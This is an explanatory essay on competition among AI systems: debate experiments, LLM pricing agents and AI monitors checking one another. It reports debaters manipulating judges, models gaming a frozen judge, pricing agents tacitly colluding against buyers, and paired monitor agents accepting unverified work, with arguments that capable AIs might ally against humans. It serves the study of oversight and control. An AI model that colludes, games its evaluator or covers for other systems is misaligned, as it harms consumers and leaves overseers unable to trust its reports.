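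In one of these experiments, each person read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only moderately better than guessing. In another, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The people who read debates started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which makes the contrast look larger than it is.

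AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers did not give them any beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One debater always had to defend a false statement, so an easily persuaded judge could switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

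The debaters in this study had no training in how to win over people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, examined what might happen if debaters learned to exploit human weaknesses. They prompted a model to argue about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side also used a manipulative style. It emphasised information the judge had seen early, used logical fallacies or professional jargon, or argued at greater length.

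Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Estimates for the four individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was large enough to rule out chance. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, and 48% of them chose it, compared with 63% of the others.

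The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But they also told the debaters which styles to use, and a debater in training could search for better ones. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories themselves, because the researchers used only four and never varied the order within a story.

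### Whether a jury is harder to fool

Several judges may compensate for one another's weaknesses if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven 71% of the time. But if they all fall for the same trick, seven judges are no better than one, and training a debater against them rewards finding a trick that works on all of them.

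Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into small juries. When the juries voted, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Overall, 61% of individual judges were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Talking over the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

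With AI judges, the result depended on whether the jury contained different models. The researchers prompted some jurors to hold a correct belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three, and requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

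Jurors tended to give in to the majority, and in panels of identical models, those in a correct minority gave in more often than those in a mistaken one. In panels of seven copies of one model, jurors in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while jurors in a mistaken minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Different models probably make less similar mistakes, so an argument that survives their discussion is more likely to be sound. None of the debaters had trained against these juries, so the experiments don't show how long a mixed panel would resist a debater that had.

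### Can debaters wear a judge down?

If a judge's verdicts get steadily worse as debaters train against it, the judge's reliability is a little like the pasture in Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Each debater gains by exploiting the judge's mistakes, but this makes the verdicts less useful to everyone who relies on them.

Unlike cattle, which change the pasture they graze, the debaters did not change the judge, so the comparison fails. If the DeepMind researchers had shown the judge Alice's earliest solutions again at the end of training, it would have judged them about as well as it did at the start. Its evaluations became shorter and more careless only because Alice had learned to write solutions that led to such evaluations.

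In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems for the approval of a frozen judge, with no critic. One judge accepted a solution in which every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The models could exploit errors of this kind from the start, and they learned to do so during training. The smallest model's accuracy was 33% before training in every case, but how much damage training did depended largely on the judge.

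| Judge, by number of parameters | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Under the best of these judges, accuracy stayed the same. The judge is not the only reason, because training this model on the correct answers didn't clearly improve its accuracy either. Wang argues that the judge's quality is a better predictor of how deeply a model will fool it than the difference in ability between the two, but 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate these explanations statistically. Nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the result is little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters, which is the case debate is meant for.

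The judge's mistakes also don't run out as fish do, because a trick that works once works again, often on unrelated problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, what Alice learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics she learned from the correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

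The debaters also don't share the loss from bad verdicts, unlike people who fish, who all lose when a stock collapses. Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to 1 however bad the verdicts are, so neither gains by holding back for the judge's sake. Bad verdicts instead harm the developer and whoever later relies on Alice's answers. The people who run the debate therefore have to impose restraint, through a word limit, a mixed jury or a better judge.

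Human judges differ in that they run out of attention, as courts do when lawyers flood them with briefs. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words partly for this reason.

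## Pricing software: rivals that learn not to compete

The designers of AI debate can make one debater's gain equal the other's loss, but nobody can do that for two shops, because both earn more if both charge more. Their customers pay those higher prices, so they want the shops to keep competing. Lobbyists who agree to stop competing save money that would have bought only influence, but a price cut isn't wasted in that way, because buyers keep what the seller gives up.

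Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, such as managers meeting to fix prices. Authorities have been more lenient towards tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without talking, partly because they think people rarely manage it. Many firms now leave their prices to software, which can track rivals' prices all day and respond within minutes. Economists have therefore begun to test whether software colludes tacitly more readily than people do.

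### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they all charge the monopoly price, they make a combined profit of 100 per period, so each makes 100 ÷ n. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and makes almost 100, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

Undercutting gains the firm 100 − 100 ÷ n now and loses it 100 ÷ n in every later period. As in the telephone companies' truce, the later losses are together worth d ÷ (1 − d) times one period's loss, where d is the discount factor. They outweigh or equal the gain if d ÷ (1 − d) is at least n − 1, which is the same as

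d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion. Five firms need at least 0.8, because each could gain 80 at once by undercutting the others but would lose only 20 in each later period.

The discount factor, d, depends on how often prices change. At an interest rate of 5% a year, firms that reset prices once a year have a d of about 0.95, which is high enough to sustain collusion among about 20 firms. If they reset prices daily, d is above 0.999, which is high enough for thousands of firms. Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to stop pricing software from colluding.

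But the condition shows only that high prices can last. Permanent competition is also an equilibrium, since a firm that expects its rivals to keep their prices low gains nothing by charging more. To collude without talking, firms have to settle on a price, notice when someone undercuts it and respond. Experiments can test whether software learns to do all this.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

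Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms with similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make. If each firm sets the price that is best for it alone, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

In this market, 94 of every 100 potential customers buy something at the competitive price, but only 73 do at the monopoly price. The higher price gains the two firms about 23 together and loses customers about 39. The difference of 16 is the value of purchases that people no longer make.

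Each firm left its prices to a Q-learning program, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program chooses among 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the last period. It keeps a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price it could charge after each pair of past prices. An entry estimates how much the firm will earn from then on. After each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

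new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate for the next period)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program starts by choosing prices at random, then gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimated value. It has no information about demand and can't communicate with its rival. Calvano and colleagues set d to 0.95 and let each pair run until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

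Pairs of programs averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Groups of three reached 64% and groups of four 56%. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found more of it.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The forced program, once free to choose again, also kept its price low instead of returning immediately to 1.78. Both programs then gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods.

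This punishment is much milder than a permanent price war, but it was enough to make the forced price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. On average, the cut lowered the forced program's long-run profit by 3–4%. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point.

The programs also competed when theory predicts they would. In this market, the threat of a permanent price war can support the monopoly price only if d is above about 0.4. When the researchers lowered d to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no record of past prices and so couldn't punish a price cut.

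### Objections to the simulations

In one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to learn, or eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise long before learning ended, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. To test this, they gave trained programs new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time. That is still tens of thousands of periods, so training in advance only partly answers the objection that learning is too slow.

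Other critics doubt that these programs collude at all. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, in which programs never find a profitable price cut. Q-learning is prone to the spurious kind because it updates only its estimate for the choice it has just made. A program that once tried a low price at a bad moment may record a poor result and never try that price again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace high prices to this way of updating.

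The forced price cut is good evidence that spurious collusion doesn't fully explain the high prices in Calvano's market, but it provides little evidence about other software. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that many firms set prices with it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other standard learning methods in every combination. The products were identical, and the cheaper seller took the whole market. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. One method, when paired with itself, stayed near the highest price allowed.

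Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers who ignore their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. If these sellers stop experimenting too soon, prices can end up competitive, collusive or somewhere in between, depending on chance. If they keep experimenting, prices become competitive. Sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more, so Wu and Zeevi expect everyone to do so, which also makes prices competitive. Apart from small experiments, the sellers in this model always choose the price that looks best for the current period, so they can't threaten one another and can collude only by mistake. The result therefore doesn't rule out deliberate collusion.

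The objections show that learning software doesn't inevitably collude and that the outcome depends heavily on the learning method. They only partly reassure buyers, because firms choose the method and prefer one that earns more. Buyers also pay the same high price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious. Spurious collusion should be easier to break, since a rival with better software can profit by undercutting.

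### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes came at about the time the software became common.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, an owner might invest in software because the local market is improving. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which should depend less on conditions near any one station.

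Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after adoption only at stations with a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors found that margins in places with two stations didn't change if only one station adopted, but rose 28% if both did.

If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors and helped stations that adopted it alone. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but we can't tell how from margins alone. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or they may just match any cut within minutes, so that neither station gains by making one. In both cases, drivers pay more. The researchers also had to infer which stations had adopted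 the software, so they may have misclassified some.

### Language models as price setters

A seller can describe the pricing task to a large language model (LLM) in a few sentences and start using it at once, without first training it at length in a market. The agents in the Andon Labs test could write to one another, but those in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) could communicate only through their prices.

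GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano's market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, punishment or the fact that the competitor was also a computer program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The cautious version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The aggressive version allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold."

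Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the aggressive wording, final prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between competition and monopoly. The cautious wording produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information. Agents given the cautious wording answered yes every time the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

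The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Agents with the cautious instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. Agents with the cautious instructions also responded more strongly when their rival changed its price, much as they would in a system of rewards and punishments.

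When one firm used the cautious wording and the other the aggressive wording, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the aggressive wording charged less than its rival and earned more. A seller may therefore have a reason to switch to the aggressive wording, which would benefit buyers.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, a better model than GPT-4. Its prices averaged 1.79, still high but lower than GPT-4's, and its profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

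Customers can pay high prices even if none of the shop owners who set up such agents wants to collude. When asked in 2024, ChatGPT said it would not help a seller collude, but models from the same family kept prices high in the experiments.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

These experiments mostly used identical agents, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced differences one at a time between agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was supposed to maximise profit. They also gave some agents less information about their rivals' past prices.

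| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One agent with less information than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
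| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and information fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to losses from a future price war, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. Collusion was no weaker between models of different sizes, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

With three sellers, prices were further above the competitive level than with two, though the agents took longer to settle. Part of the larger gap may come from a lower competitive price, since that price usually falls when a seller joins. Five sellers failed to collude within the experiment. Impatience probably doesn't explain this, because the formula for identical products says five sellers need a discount factor of only 0.8 to sustain collusion. Agreeing on a price without talking seems to get harder as the group grows.

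Fish and colleagues found that prices averaged 1.69 whether or not agents were told to prefer earlier profits, though agents given the instruction wrote about price wars more often. This need not contradict the results on patience, because the instructions weren't equally strong. Fish's agents were told only to prefer earlier profits, as any seller with a discount factor below 1 does, even a very patient one. The short-sighted agents in Keppo's experiment had little reason to protect future profits.

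### Why some models collude and others don't

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers, each run by the cheapest available model from one of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. It covered 11 kinds of market, some with four copies of one model and others with a mixture, and ran each kind 20 times. Markets with only Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek, and zero for GPT. The GPT agents made no extra profit because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they were competing.

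Four sellers can therefore collude strongly, although four of Keppo's agents priced only 11% above the competitive level. Both studies found fairly weak collusion among four DeepSeek agents, so the model may explain more of the difference than the number of sellers. Lee's GPT result comes from the small GPT-5 nano and doesn't apply to every OpenAI model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) put three sellers in each market. The full GPT-5 and two other leading models kept prices above the competitive level, while most of the small open models ended up below it.

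In Lee's experiment, mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini agents were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them there. Markets with Claude agents were less collusive than expected, because Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. Only markets with one of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents were enough to stop any market from settling.

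Gemini led prices up but earned the least of the three colluding models in mixed markets, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A law that punished whoever raised prices first could therefore miss the sellers who profited most.

The way a seller connects a model to the market also matters. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements with identical products. In one, the model saw the full record of both firms' prices and set a single price every period, as in Fish's experiments. These agents kept prices well above cost. In the other, the model saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew prices. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. If a high price earned little,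 the model gave it a lower probability, which made it hard for both agents to settle into charging more.

A seller might choose the second arrangement just because it uses the model less often and costs less. This choice could explain some of the field's conflicting results, since researchers rarely use the same set-up, but it can't explain all of them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, copied Fish's set-up but used DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious wording again led to higher prices, and 76% of those runs ended above the competitive price. With the aggressive wording, the average price was below it. Garra therefore replicated Fish's finding that wording matters, but not the finding that both wordings keep prices high.

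### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents based on GPT-5-mini respond to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no reliable improvement from a written ban. They used a different market, in which two firms chose how much of several products to sell. Such firms can collude by each leaving a product to the other, and an agent might not recognise that the ban covers this.

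Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues got much better results from enforcement. They published rules with penalties, and a separate program watched the market and imposed a penalty when it found evidence of coordination. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without any rules and 5.6% of the 90 runs with enforcement. The program didn't change the agents' decisions directly, so the improvement came from how the agents responded to the rules and penalties.

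Garra also tested penalties by subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits. If a firm gains 20 by overcharging and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, damages of 200 would cancel the gain on average. The damages have to grow with the overcharge to keep cancelling the gain. A fixed fine doesn't grow, and in the economic model that inspired the experiment, it has no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges. With damages, agents given the cautious instructions charged close to the competitive price, and the difference between the two wordings was no longer significant.

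These penalties worked in markets where the experimenter knew the competitive price or could recognise coordination. A real authority would have to estimate the competitive price from costs and demand it can't fully observe. It would punish honest sellers if its estimate were too low, and let customers keep overpaying if its estimate were too high.

The strongest remedy in Garra's study was a new seller that charged random prices. It pushed prices below the competitive level for that market under both wordings. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with Q-learning, where a seller that entered and left at random reduced collusion more than any other change they tried. But a real newcomer has to make money, unlike Garra's random seller, and may earn more by joining the others at a high price.

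Keppo's results suggest two further remedies: keeping rivals' data apart and encouraging sellers to use different kinds of software. The case for keeping data apart is stronger, because sellers need to know one another's prices to punish a price cut. But hiding public prices could also weaken competition, because shoppers use them to find the cheapest seller. Restricting the private data that rivals share through a common supplier avoids this problem. Using different software disrupted collusion when an LLM was paired with a Q-learning program, but Lee's mixtures of LLMs often did not disrupt it.

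Regulators can also test the software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a regulator could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a copy of the market, which it can't do with a human manager. It could then force a rival's price down and see whether the program punishes the cut. With LLMs, the regulator would need the model, the instructions, the data the agent sees and the schedule on which it sets prices, because changing any of these can turn a collusive agent into a competitive one.

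## Setting AI systems to watch one another: would they collude?

Developers could also use competition to check the work of AI systems. As in AI debate, one system would do a job and another would earn a reward for finding faults in the work. The plan fails if the two systems do better by covering for each other, a problem economists have studied in firms whose owners can't supervise the workers themselves.

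### The price of an honest supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1986, describes an owner who hires a supervisor to check a sample of a worker's output and report how many pieces are faulty. If the supervisor and the worker can't trade favours, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage and get an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, a flat wage no longer ensures honesty, because the supervisor gains from even a small bribe.

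Suppose hiding a fault is worth 40 to the worker. Bribes are awkward to pay, and in a 1992 version of the model, Tirole assumed that part of their value is lost in the transfer. If a quarter is lost, the worker's best offer is worth 30 to the supervisor, so the owner must pay the supervisor at least 30 to report the fault. If half is lost, 20 is enough.

These rewards needn't make supervision much more expensive. If the supervisor finds a fault in one month out of ten, a reward of 30 averages 3 a month, so the owner can lower the monthly wage by 3. A supervisor who dislikes an uncertain income will want some extra pay, and that extra pay is what the threat of collusion costs the owner. This calculation assumes that the supervisor can hide a fault but can't invent one.

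Tirole thought most of the hidden favours would not be money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organisations usually sided with their workers and told managers little. Long relationships make such favours easier to trade, which may be one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

Between AI systems, a bribe could be anything that raises the other system's score. One system can approve another's work in return for approval when they swap roles. Systems with long-term goals might also accept a promise of future influence. A designer can make such bribes less valuable by ensuring that the system under inspection controls nothing that affects the inspector's score or goals. If bribes lose all their value, the flat wage works again.

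### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that designers can make collusion difficult even among systems far more capable than people. He restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which lists conditions that help or hinder collusion and the design choices that affect them.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice |
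|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems propose answers |
| A plan that survives a defector | A plan that needs everyone | Several critics, any of which can expose a lie |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Separate proposers and critics |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Each part receives only the messages it needs |
| Repeated, visible decisions | Single decisions, little visibility | Fixed models with no memory of past tasks |
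| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Information limited to the task |

Drexler expects engineers to want most of these features anyway. Several different critics, for example, will catch more honest mistakes than one. If he is right, people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

Convenience can also make collusion easier, because companies tend to pick the best model for every role and let their agents remember past work. In a forum comment, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one reader argued that many identical copies of one model look more like the single agent Drexler's critics feared than like his varied services. The reader also noted that the copies didn't persist independently. That supports Drexler's view, because systems that forget one another can't easily trade favours.

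### Christiano on what training rewards

In *On heterogeneous objectives*, Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, defends systems whose parts have different objectives. He starts with the case against them. Two agents can each steal a cookie, worth 1, every day. If one steals and the other intervenes, the thief loses 2 and the other gains 1. Because they meet every day, each can let the other steal as long as the favour is returned, much as rival sellers keep prices high. They can do this even though each would profit that day by stopping the other, which seems enough to deter theft.

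Allowing only one meeting rules that out, but the agents may still be able to make binding commitments or predict each other's choices. Christiano describes a series of such fixes, each leaving another way to collude. He concedes that if several agents pursue long-term goals, a designer should expect them to end up serving some compromise between those goals.

His defence concerns systems that developers train to do well on each immediate task. The standard training method makes small changes that would have improved the system's score on the cases it has just seen. For simple enough problems, the system's average score provably ends up nearly as good as any fixed alternative would have achieved on the same cases. Suppose an inspector ignores 10,000 thefts when reporting each would have earned 1 point. An alternative that reported them all would have scored 10,000 more, so training moves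 the inspector towards reporting. The comparison takes the cases as they came, so it doesn't count any favours the inspector might have received later.

The pricing experiments fit this account, since Calvano's programs mostly stopped colluding when future profits had little weight in their calculations. But Christiano's proof covers only problems in which a series of small improvements reliably leads to the best solution, and training a large neural network is not a problem of that kind. He acknowledges that training might produce a system with goals of its own, which could collude. The defence is also weaker for an agent that works for days towards a distant result than for one that answers a single question.

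### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that designers can't count on blocking every way for AI systems to collude. If twenty systems are much more capable than their overseers, and all of them would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they may find a way to cooperate that the overseers missed, even if the overseers arranged the rewards to make betrayal look best. The systems need only something to gain together and enough insight into one another to know who will keep a bargain, even if their values differ. People lack that insight into AI systems, so they would not be part of the bargain.

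Drexler answered that a claim this sweeping would need something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities don't justify dismissing a promising approach. Christiano likewise asked for the argument's assumptions to be made explicit.

One of those assumptions is that the systems have something to gain together. Suppose two systems each value control of a resource at 100 and get nothing while people control it. Although they are rivals for it, both would prefer to take it from people and toss a coin for it, which is worth 50 to each on average. Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but doubts that anyone can train goals so precisely. Christiano thinks that nearly opposite goals already help a lot, because they leave few deals that benefit both systems.

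Yudkowsky also thinks the watching itself is dangerous, because a system that detects deception has to be good at reasoning about deception. He would rather build one system for a narrow engineering problem, train it not to think about minds, and shut the project down if the system starts to.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion from more familiar examples. It concerns systems whose goals differ from one another's and from what people want. In its main example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often, have more background in common, and can make counter-offers before the tribe hears of them. They end up dividing the land between themselves. AI systems might likewise negotiate with one another faster and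 more precisely than with people.

One reader replied that systems with partly human-friendly goals might side with people instead, as the Allies formed a coalition against the Axis in the Second World War. The colonial example also assumes that the powers can meet whenever they like, which Drexler wants designers to prevent. The example is a stronger argument about AI systems that companies have released to trade and negotiate freely than about a few components in a controlled system.

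### Brin's rival individuals

In his 2023 *Wired* essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposes restraining AI systems by setting them against one another, as societies have done with powerful people through courts, markets, elections and science. Someone facing a brilliant and hostile lawyer hires another lawyer. Brin would give each AI system a registered identity tied to a physical location, so that others could refuse to deal with unregistered systems. Systems that exposed wrongdoing by others would earn rewards.

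Registration gives a system a reputation to lose, but a reputation requires a lasting identity and a record of past conduct, which also help systems trade favours. Drexler would prevent this by using components with no memory of past tasks, and Tirole's firms do so by rotating their supervisors. Brin's proposal keeps both identities and records, so its rewards for exposing others must be large enough to outweigh the trust that rivals build up over time. It is also unclear how much losing one registration would matter to a model that runs as thousands of copies.

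### Can the systems make credible promises?

If two systems can't rely on each other's promises, each has to worry that the other will report it. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to solve this by understanding each other's reasoning. Nobody can yet test that on systems far beyond human ability, but experiments can show what sustains collusion among current ones.

In October 2026, Cahyono had pairs of AI agents check each other's assessments of computer code (*Sticky Collusion*, 2026). The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading a complete log, but the logs were far too long to send through the channel between the agents. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything. But agents got 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earned points. Pairs that never received a reward never accepted each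 other's work.

For each of three models, Cahyono had 15 pairs of agents play until both agents in a pair had accepted twice, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
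| A penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No reward, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| No reward, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents kept colluding after the reward for it ended, including in pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement. This is weak evidence that the agents could make credible promises, because an agent could earn its points whatever its partner did. After a newcomer replaced its partner, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts without the reward, although the newcomer never did the same in return. The remaining agent seems to have been acting more out of habit than as part of a bargain.

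Unlike Tirole's supervisor, the agents also weren't hiding known faults for each other. When Cahyono let the full logs through and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment supports Drexler's advice to erase memory, but erasing only part of it often failed. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would keep a promise when doing so left them worse off.

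### Do copies of one model count as rivals?

Suppose two copies of a model inspect each other's work. If both stay silent about faults, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma like the telephone companies', so in ordinary game theory both report.

But a copy may expect the other copy to think as it does. Suppose both plan to stay silent, and each believes that if it switches to reporting, the other will switch too with probability b. Switching is then worth 5 × (1 − b) + 1 × b, or 5 − 4b, which is less than the 3 each gets when both stay silent if b is above one half. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium based on this reasoning and shows that exact copies would settle on the shared choice that is best for them all. Philosophers disagree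 about whether the reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Many models reason this way in practice. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-off choice of this kind. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight betrayed the other player essentially every time. When told how similar the two players were, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and stopped at higher levels.

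The models mostly explained their cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. Kundu and colleagues want to help AI agents cooperate where that is useful, but two inspectors who reasoned this way would cover for each other. The paper also cites an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured this kind of reasoning more, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so they may be following a cue in the instructions more than any insight into the other player. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, as Drexler would expect.

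*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by picking the same answer without communicating. Models from the same family coordinated better than models from a mix of families, so using different families should make silent coordination harder. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes made coordination worse. This is weak evidence against the idea that better thinkers converge, because these questions had no correct answer to converge on.

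Using different models does not guarantee that agents will act as rivals. In Cahyono's experiment, when a new agent running a different model joined a colluding agent and the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

### Is one defector enough?

Drexler's argument depends heavily on designs in which a single honest critic can expose the rest. Suppose twenty systems know about a fault, and each has a 95% chance of staying silent. The chance that all twenty stay silent is only 36% if they decide independently, but 95% if they are copies that always make the same choice. Adding critics therefore helps much less if they all run on one model.

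Cahyono's newcomers show that an honest critic may not stay honest if its own reward favours approval. Without the reward, a single newcomer stopped joint acceptance in every run, and with two of the three models it also made the remaining agent accept less often. While the reward continued, many newcomers learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in half the runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

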